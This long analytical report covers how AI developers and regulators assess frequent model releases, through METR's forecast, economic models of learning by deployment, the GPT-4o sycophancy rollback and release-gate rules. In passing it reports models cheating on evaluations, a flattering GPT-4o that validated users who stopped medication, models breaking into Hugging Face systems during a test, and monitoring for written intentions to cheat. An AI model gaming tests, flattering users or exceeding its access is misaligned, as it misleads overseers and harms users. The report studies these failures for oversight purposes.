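In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by asking whether it was a small enough step from GPT-5 for an earlier conclusion to still apply. METR had concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either of two dangers, AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or AI that can support itself and evade shutdown without human help. It defined incremental development as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it can do in the world.

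METR first estimated the model's time horizon on software tasks at 2 hours 42 minutes, about 18% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. This increase is close to the steps in the example above. The margin of error ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours, but METR notes that errors for different models tend to go in the same direction, since much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The comparison between the two models is therefore more reliable than either estimate alone.

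METR then estimated how far OpenAI could get in the next six months. It extrapolated the growth in time horizons over the past few years and assumed that OpenAI might already have had a model this good 60 days earlier. A pessimistic estimate from the resulting range of forecasts was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought that most ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too short for either danger, partly because AI agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on tests. In METR's experience, agents that could solve hard, hour-long programming tasks also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

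This method avoids the worst effects of the moving baseline. METR compared the new model with the previous one, but it also compared the trend with a level of danger that does not depend on any model. If each new model had scored slightly higher than the last, the forecast would have risen towards that level, and the "low risk" label would eventually have stopped applying.

The method works when progress follows the earlier trend, when the measured ability is a good guide to the danger, and when the evaluator knows enough about how the developer made the model. METR acknowledged these conditions. A breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and METR had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. It relied on unverified statements from OpenAI, such as the claim that the company had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR also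 acknowledged that its definition was partly circular. If "incremental" means a small gain in ability, predicting that incremental development is safe does not help estimate how soon a large gain will come. METR planned to define future forecasts by time or computing power instead.

A trend across releases is also of little use unless evaluators can measure the latest model reliably. Counting runs in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated as successes would have raised METR's estimate for that model only to about 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a year later, the same choice changed the estimate so much that METR trusted none of its figures.

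METR's assessment does not cover slow effects on society, and METR says that it did not assess misuse, persuasion or widespread use. Its description "low-risk incremental improvement" therefore does not apply to the product as a whole.

### Drift in medical devices

US regulation of medical devices is a similar case with a longer history. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can usually sell a moderate-risk device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way. Over a long chain of such clearances, the last device can therefore have little in common with the first, even though each one resembled the one before it.

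*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traces such chains for AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had a predicate without any AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. The clearance of software that looks for disease can therefore trace back to software that measures something in an image, though the two can fail in quite different ways.

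The study measured drift in what devices are and do, and did not find that the drift had hurt patients. The researchers found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. That is mildly reassuring, but recalls are a poor measure of slow harm, because nobody has a clear reason to recall a tool that makes doctors slightly worse at their work. Medical device rules are also stricter than any that apply to most chatbots. A manufacturer has to name its predicate and argue that the new device is similar to it, which is why outsiders could reconstruct the chains. AI developers choose their own comparisons and can change them from one release to the next.

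### Accumulation across society

So far the small steps have been versions of a product. Others have asked what happens when many different uses of AI add up.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how, even within a single service, components from several companies can turn a small input into a large result. In its example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second company's software classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a third party's model writes a crisis response. The passing complaint becomes a formal report to the employer, although each component does roughly what its maker intended.

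The paper is conceptual and does not measure these cascades, which unfold within one exchange rather than over years. It is relevant to small releases because the size of a change in a model is a poor guide to the size of its effects. An update that makes a model slightly more likely to report distress could send many more employees into the formal process, and the model's developer would not see the increase. Neumann and Singh observe that each company usually sees and controls only its own part of the chain, so the rest stays hidden even when the model is openly available.

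In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. The better-known type is a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative type, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage, but they interact and leave society less able to absorb shocks. Eventually a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse. On this view, a reviewer who looks only at the final shock will misjudge the cause, because the earlier damage left society unable to withstand it.

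*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society gradually, without a final shock. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, cooperation and attention. If AI can supply these more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace human participation a little at a time. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies instead of wages, for example, has less to lose from ignoring workers. People can normally use their influence in one area to correct problems in another, such as by voting for limits on companies. In this account, they lose influence in all areas at once, even if every AI system follows instructions and nobody wants the result.

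The argument depends largely on whether people have influence because institutions need them or because they have rights. Governments with large oil revenues depend less on taxing their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained a strong one with large oil revenues. If established institutions can keep serving people whose labour they no longer need, the argument is much weaker. However, a few decades of oil wealth in one country are limited evidence about an economy in which most human work has lost its value.

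Neither account rests on measurements of the whole process, and it is hard to say what observation would refute them. But parts of the process can be measured. The gap in young workers' employment that the Stanford payroll study found widened by an average of about a third of a percentage point a month between July 2025 and June 2026. Few people would notice that from one month to the next. The accumulated change stands out, whatever its cause, because the researchers kept November 2022 as their point of comparison.

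### Would someone notice in time?

The main objection to this argument is that institutions adapt between releases. Schools can change their exams, employers can redesign training, and courts can apply old laws to new products. Small releases make this easier. If a risk quadruples over ten releases, people have nine chances to notice before the last one, but with a single release that has the same total effect, they have none. Concern about cumulative effects is therefore not a reason to prefer fewer, larger releases unless the longer gaps allow much better testing.

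This argument is strong for effects that show up quickly. Having many chances to notice helps less with slower effects. Because of the evidence lag, institutions could still be waiting for a study of the first step when the ninth has already happened.

Institutions can also adapt by lowering their standards. Anthropic acknowledges that it promised, in an earlier version of its policy, to keep the risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It says it now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The US government dropped its rules on cumulative impact after more than forty years. Some of the reasons given for these decisions are good. But an argument that relies on institutions to respond to accumulating harm has to allow for the possibility that they will lower their standards.

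Another objection is that fixed thresholds already catch changes that build up over many small releases. This is largely right for dangerous abilities. A rule against releasing a model without safeguards once it can help a novice make a biological weapon applies however many small steps led there, so the choice of baseline hardly matters.

Such thresholds are hardest to apply when a model is close to them, which is also when they matter most. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When one model is just below the threshold and the next is only slightly better, it is tempting to reach the same verdict again.

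Developers also revise the thresholds themselves. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research twice and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once. The company describes the first change as mostly a clarification. The July change made clear that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The revisions are public and explained, so they are not evidence of bad faith, but they do mean that the thresholds are only partly fixed.

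Most long-term effects have no threshold at which a developer should stop and investigate. For example, nobody has said how large a fall in trainee hiring, or how much emotional dependence on chatbots, should prompt this. Any number would be hard to justify, and holding one company to it would be unfair when many products contribute to the effect. But researchers can still record conditions before a technology spreads and keep comparing later conditions with that baseline, without first agreeing on how much change is too much.

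## Whether releasing a system is the way to learn its harms

Some AI developers argue that the way to find a system's harms is to release it, because real use reveals problems nobody thought to test for. This approach is called learning by deployment. If the argument is right, frequent releases are a kind of assessment, and delaying them delays the evidence. The strength of the argument depends mostly on how soon a harm becomes visible and whether people can still undo what they did before then.

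### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases a system, watches how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of the idea, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. It argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because people and institutions can adapt and make rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

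According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump. In that case, developers would learn little about the dangerous system from weaker ones, so it made sense to treat each system more cautiously than its abilities seemed to require. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over. On this view, releasing a system improves safety because developers can see how people misuse it and society has time to adjust.

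OpenAI also qualifies the argument, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. If a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might test it only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release things the model had made instead of the model itself.

OpenAI gives GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of its older, more cautious approach. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025). In his view, GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released it in stages and shared what it learned at each one. The stages ran from February to November 2019, so if Brundage is right, iterative deployment originally took nine months for a single model,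 far longer than today's release intervals.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He also writes that society has to understand and integrate each new level of AI ability, which "requires time". This is hard to reconcile with releases a few weeks apart, unless people take up new models much more slowly than companies release them.

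The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, rejects releasing the most dangerous systems to learn their harms. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that a decent chance of extinction is a reason to wait rather than build the system and find out. This seems right for any harm that would leave nobody to learn from it, but it is less decisive for lost skills or emotional dependence, which people would survive and could study.

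### How quickly people adopt what companies release

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society has more time than the pace of AI releases suggests. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish advances in AI from its adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. A company can release a model in a day, but a hospital has to test it, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors are most dangerous.

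They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In a survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 follow-up, they pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to figures Altman posted, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using one on a given day almost a year after OpenAI first offered one.

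Altman's figures also show how quickly a developer can change this. With GPT-5, OpenAI changed the default in a product people already used, so that the system chose automatically when to reason. Within days, the share of free users who used reasoning rose to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers who did rose from 7% to 24%.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that many companies use AI but that their use is still fairly limited. Most French firms with 20 or more employees use generative AI, but in June the French Treasury still described that use as modest. Both findings cover only France and predate the models of autumn 2026.

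Slow adoption supports OpenAI's argument in one way, because changes that are hard to undo, such as closing a training programme, also build up slowly. But it also delays evidence of harm, since a firm that uses a chatbot only for occasional emails can't discover whether trainees who rely on it all day will learn their jobs. Adoption is also uneven. Pupils can use a new model for homework on the day it comes out, while their school may need years to change its exams.

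### A model in which time reveals harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the best-known economic case for adopting new technology slowly. In its model, an economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will cause a "disaster" at some unknown date. Disasters include mass unemployment and damage to democracy from disinformation. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't go back, and they keep suffering damage that grows as the technology improves.

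Society learns about the danger only through the passage of time. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so every quiet year makes it a little less likely that one is coming at all:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of harm (μ) and a disaster arrival rate (λ) of 0.05 a year, so a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Ten weeks without a disaster lower the chance of harm from 20% to about 19.8%. Ninety such weeks, enough for nine releases ten weeks apart, lower it to about 18.7%, and lowering it to 10% takes 16 years without a disaster. A developer that reports no serious trouble since its last release therefore gives very little reassurance about harms of this kind.

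In the model, a sector should switch when its immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. To see how long that takes, the researchers assume that:

- the old technology improves by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 4% a year
- both technologies start at the same quality, and the new one suits every sector equally well
- half of the sectors that have switched can't go back after a disaster
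- the yearly damage is between one and five times a sector's output

Every sector should be using the new technology after about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, but only after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the very large future benefits. This result depends on the damage being large. When the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster progress speeds up adoption.

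The exact number of years is only a rough guide, partly because the 20% is simply twice the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The model also assumes that the new technology starts out only as good as the old one, so switching brings no gain at first. Under that assumption, even the safest sector waits about 18 years in the slower-growth case. If the new technology started out 20% better, that sector would switch after about three years, but full adoption would still take about 35 years. The case for starting late therefore depends much more on these assumptions than the case for leaving the most dangerous uses until last.

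Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, as with release timing. A tax on use can correct this. For each sector it should equal

μλη(δ − γ)*Q*/(ρ − *g*),

where η is the chance that the sector can't go back, δ is the damage to society, γ is the part the company bears, *Q* is the new technology's quality, ρ is the discount rate and *g* is the technology's growth rate. The tax is high where the danger is likely, permanent and mostly someone else's problem. It eventually falls to zero if society learns about the danger faster than the technology improves (λ greater than *g*).

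A government may not know enough to set a separate tax for every sector. A single tax delays adoption but can't change which sectors go first, so it fully solves the problem only if the uses that are worst for society are also worst for the companies that adopt them. Acemoglu and Lensman give disinformation on social media as a possible exception, since it could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platform.

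Their alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely and the others have to wait until a set date. The researchers prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation, and that combining it with a tax generally works better than either alone. The regulator still has to know roughly which uses are most dangerous.

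### A model in which use reveals harm

The equation for μ does not include how many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn. Gans (2024) builds his reply, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, on that possibility. He calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and doubts that it works well for effects that depend on how people respond. For example, researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes good essays, but they can't easily find out there whether pupils will lose motivation, or whether they will gain more from personal tutoring than they lose.

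In his model, society makes two decisions about adoption, one now and one later. Adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*. If everyone adopts now, any harm becomes visible before the second decision. A payoff in the second period is worth β times as much as one today.

Take *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and β = 0.9. Without any learning, adoption pays if *b* is greater than μ*d*, so the chance of harm has to be below 0.25. Now suppose that use reveals harm and society can reverse its decision. The first period is worth *b* − μ*d*. If the technology proves harmful, society stops and gets nothing more. If it proves harmless, which has a chance of 1 − μ, society continues and gains another *b*. The total is

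*b* − μ*d* + β(1 − μ)*b*,

which is positive when

μ < (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β*b*) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39.

When the chance of harm is between 0.25 and 0.39, society expects to lose in the first period but adopts anyway, because what it learns is worth more than the loss. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would make the upper limit 0.61. The sign is an error, because the draft's own proof gives a loss of 0.55 at a 50% chance of harm.) Gans published the final paper in 2025 with the same general conclusion, that learning from use favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

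If adoption is irreversible, society can discover the harm and still be unable to stop it. Suppose a share *x* of society adopts now, and any harm becomes visible with probability *x*. The expected payoff is then

(*x* + β)(*b* − μ*d*) + βμ(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The last term is the value of learning, which is zero if nobody adopts, because there is nothing to learn from, or if everyone does, because nobody is left to use the lesson. Adopting everywhere at once is best only if μ is below *b*/((1 + β)*d* − β*b*), which is about 0.15. At a 20% chance of harm, it is best to start with about 69% of society, and at 25%, with half. Above about 29%, society should not adopt at all. These last three figures are calculated from the payoff above, because the draft's printed formula for partial adoption does not follow from it.

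So Gans supports releasing a system to learn its harms only in some cases. If adoption can't be undone, the highest chance of harm at which everyone should adopt at once falls from 39% to 15%, with the same benefit and damage. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), his commentary for a general audience, recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

Reducing the damage also helps. If better protection against fraud or support for displaced workers cut *d* from 4 to 3, the reversible threshold would rise from 0.39 to 0.49, and the threshold for full irreversible adoption would rise from 0.15 to 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a different argument, and want governments to prioritize resilience over restrictions on who can have the technology.

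### When harm is slow to appear

Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm before the next decision. For slow effects this is the assumption that matters most, and it is easy to relax. Let *s* be the chance that an existing harm becomes visible in time. If it doesn't, which has a chance of 1 − *s*, society carries on and suffers a second period of damage. With reversible adoption, the payoff becomes

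*b* − μ*d* + β[(1 − μ)*b* + μ(1 − *s*)(*b* − *d*)],

and adoption pays when

μ < (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β[*sb* + (1 − *s*)*d*]).

The threshold is Gans's 0.39 when *s* is 1, and 0.25 when *s* is 0, the same as with no learning. At *s* = 0.2 it is 0.27, so most of the extra reason that learning gives to adopt early is gone.

If a harm takes two years to appear on average, and is equally likely to appear in any week until it does, the chance of seeing it within ten weeks is about 9%. Ten weeks with no visible harm after a full release would then lower a 20% chance of harm only to about 18.5%, while in Gans's version they would lower it to zero. But if a skill takes a year to fade, there is no chance of seeing the harm in the first ten weeks, so seeing none during that time is not evidence of safety.

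Two periods may be too few, however, because a harm that is still hidden at the second decision may show by the fifth, and society can stop then. The last column of the table covers any number of decisions, with the same values of *b*, *d* and β.

| Chance that harm shows before the next decision | Threshold with two periods | Threshold with unlimited periods |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.77 |
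| 50% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 9% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Over a long period, learning by deployment can be worthwhile even for slow harms, as long as society can stop using the system and the damage ends when it does. This condition is hard to meet because the longer a harm stays hidden, the more time people have to build their work and habits around the system. If nobody can undo full adoption, the unlimited threshold drops to 0.25 no matter how quickly the harm appears, and starting with part of society may be better still.

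The calculation also assumes that someone is looking for harms. Without measurements from before adoption, *s* may stay close to zero for years, and releasing a system does not fund them.

### Learning from partial release

Society has options between waiting and releasing a system to everyone. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both learning from use and learning from time in one model. The two can depend on each other, since some side effects become visible only when a technology is in use and enough time has passed.

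One proposal is to cap how far a company can scale up a technology by each date. The regulator raises the cap when the evidence is favorable and holds it when the evidence is unfavorable. This rule provably gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much it stands to gain. A company that privately learns of a danger can always go slower than the cap, and in the proposal's model this never leaves society worse off. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and knows society's own costs and benefits, which would be difficult with a general-purpose chatbot.

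Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a controlled trial, then approve or withdraw it after the trial. They find that taxes on harm are not enough because developers and regulators disagree about the risks, and the regulator can't observe what a developer expects.

How much people learn from a partial release depends on its design. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, distinguishes between what a firm learns in a pilot and what it learns by putting a system into full production. Lessons that apply only to one fragile setup are of little use once the firm switches to another AI model. A small pilot can still be valuable if it maps how the work is done and builds tests that can be used on any model. The same should hold for society.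 A trial in 50 schools that keep good records could reveal more about learning than a release to every pupil in the country with no records kept.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering. Users posted examples in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and supported people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company described what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

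The update combined several changes that had each looked useful on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The company had considered the update fairly subtle and had not planned to announce it.

OpenAI's standard test results looked good before the release, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured flattery. A small group of ordinary users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the scores and the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

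This is close to an ideal case for Gans's argument. Within days, wide use revealed a problem that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could restore the old model in about 24 hours. In the terms of his model, harm showed almost at once and adoption was reversible. Waiting alone would have achieved little, because nobody was measuring flattery and another month of the same tests would have produced the same good scores. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, makes the general point that the case for a pause depends on learning something during it.

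But OpenAI could have found this fault without releasing the update to everyone. Its testers had already noticed something, and it could have written a test for flattery, as it did afterwards. More worryingly, the small trial was also a way to learn from use, and its result was misleading. People tend to approve of being flattered, so their approval was a poor measure of whether it was good for them. The problem became obvious when users compared extreme examples in public. A milder version, or one that appeared only in private conversations about personal troubles, could have passed the same trial and stayed in place.

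Something like this may have happened with the version that OpenAI restored. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies on a test designed to provoke them had fallen to less than 6%, from 14.5% for GPT-4o. Much of the flattery had therefore remained after the withdrawal in April. In October 2025, 17 months after GPT-4o's release, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With hundreds of millions of users, that amounts to more than a million people. The estimate does not show that flattery caused the attachment, or that the attachment was harmful in every case.

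The strength of this attachment became clear only when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, the company brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, and some of those users protested again.

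The protests show that how easily a company can withdraw a system depends on how long people have used it. In April, OpenAI withdrew a version that was a few days old, and users were mostly relieved. In August, it tried to withdraw a model that people had used for fifteen months and reversed the decision after they protested, although withdrawing it was technically just as easy. The protests do not prove harm, because people also object when they lose a tool that serves them well.

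## Testing requirements before release

A release gate is a test or approval that a model must pass before its developer releases it. A gate can stop only the problems its designers chose to check for. The flattering GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's required tests because none of them measured flattery. Even when a gate does cover a problem, how well it works depends on who judges the results and how much time they have.

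### How a gate works

A pre-release review needs a trigger, such as a planned release, the amount of computing power used in training, or a test score that suggests a dangerous ability. The developer then gathers evidence, usually test results, a description of its safeguards and sometimes reports from external evaluators. Under most AI rules so far, the developer itself compares this evidence with a standard and decides whether to approve the release, approve it with conditions or hold the model back.

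A testing requirement also has to specify what happens if the results are still inconclusive at the deadline. Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger have to wait, usually for 30 days, and may then go ahead unless the authorities have asked for more information or gone to court. A new drug, by contrast, stays off the US market until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, even if the agency misses its review deadline. If tests of an AI model were inconclusive at the deadline, a rule like the one for mergers would allow its release by default, while a rule like the one for drugs would delay release until a regulator approved it.

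### Company gates in late 2026

OpenAI tightened its safety checks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, separates a model's use into three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

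The review before employees use a model matters because the model then gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI checks for unwanted behaviour and assesses how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if, for example, it writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning. Before a public release, the company runs more safety tests and automated attacks and, for its most capable models, brings in outsiders. Staff also review the monitoring warnings from employees' use of the model, so the final decision draws on some evidence from real use. This partly addresses Hobbhahn's objection that public release is too late a deadline for testing.

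OpenAI also wants structured safety documents completed before any further frontier training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Tests sometimes give no clear answer, as happened to Apollo with Claude Opus 4.6. In ordinary testing, a developer that only looks for bad results can then carry on, but in a safety case the missing answer leaves a gap in the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such documents an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

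Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI still released it two days later, with stronger safeguards. The review had taken longer than two days, since the company had said in August that the model might reach that level.

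Other companies time their assessments differently. Anthropic publishes its regular Risk Reports on a set schedule, whether or not it is about to release a model. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes an outline that most company policies share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for evaluations. Each company writes its own standard, judges its own evidence and can revise the standard later. Some revision is necessary. According to eWeek, OpenAI called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. But a company can also revise a standard because it is inconvenient, and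 outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the reason.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

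A developer that signs the code promises to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market. The assessment must always cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer sets its own measurable risk levels for these dangers, adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office but does not need the office's approval to release the model.

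A developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and already has an interim report that justifies the release. This three-week delay is about as long as OpenAI's shortest interval between releases in autumn 2026.

The code requires that evaluation teams, inside or outside the company, have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. Its best-known number comes from an appendix, which gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate time for most risks and methods. Because this is an example, a developer that allows ten days has not automatically broken the code, but it would need a good reason why ten were enough. As earlier sections showed, published testing windows are usually shorter than 20 business days.

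Developers also have to bring in qualified external evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already fully assessed. The new model must pose no materially different danger and score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor increases that add no material risk), and there must be no other reason to expect more risk. The second applies if the developer searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

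The exception for similar models is sensible when releases are weeks apart, because it lets the few available evaluators skip models that barely differ from the last one. But the developer decides whether the exception applies. The next model can also be compared with one that was itself released under the exception, so small increases in risk could add up.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that it said went far beyond the Act. Meta therefore has to show that it complies in some other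 way.

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year, when its AI Office held technical talks with developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, restrict or withdraw models, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

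The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue. A developer would lose more than that by waiting four weeks only if its revenue fell by over 39% during those weeks, which is unlikely when customers can keep paying for the old model. So the fine is large enough to make a developer wait if the developer expects the AI Office to notice a breach and prove it. Both are harder when the rule requires only "appropriate" testing time. The chairs who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to review the code about every two years. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks would release about ten between reviews.

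OpenAI's public documents suggest that the code leaves companies leeway. For the four mandatory dangers, the code requires measurable risk levels based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as the company's summary for EU and Californian law, sets such levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. The published text therefore does not define a level of manipulation risk that would block a release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. This argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model, and the company may have given the AI Office more detail in private.

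### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

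A large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, summarising its assessment and how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law does not prescribe particular tests, set a minimum testing period or give an official the power to approve a release.

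The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. Once the act takes effect, which is due to happen on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

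These laws mostly require companies to keep promises they wrote themselves. This is still an improvement, because before 2026 a developer could drop a safety policy without breaking any law specifically meant to prevent that. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in less than eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity is a stronger deterrent than the fine for a developer in a hurry.

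### The United States in 2026

In 2026, the US government introduced a much stronger check before release without passing a law. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the president would have needed authority from Congress to impose it.

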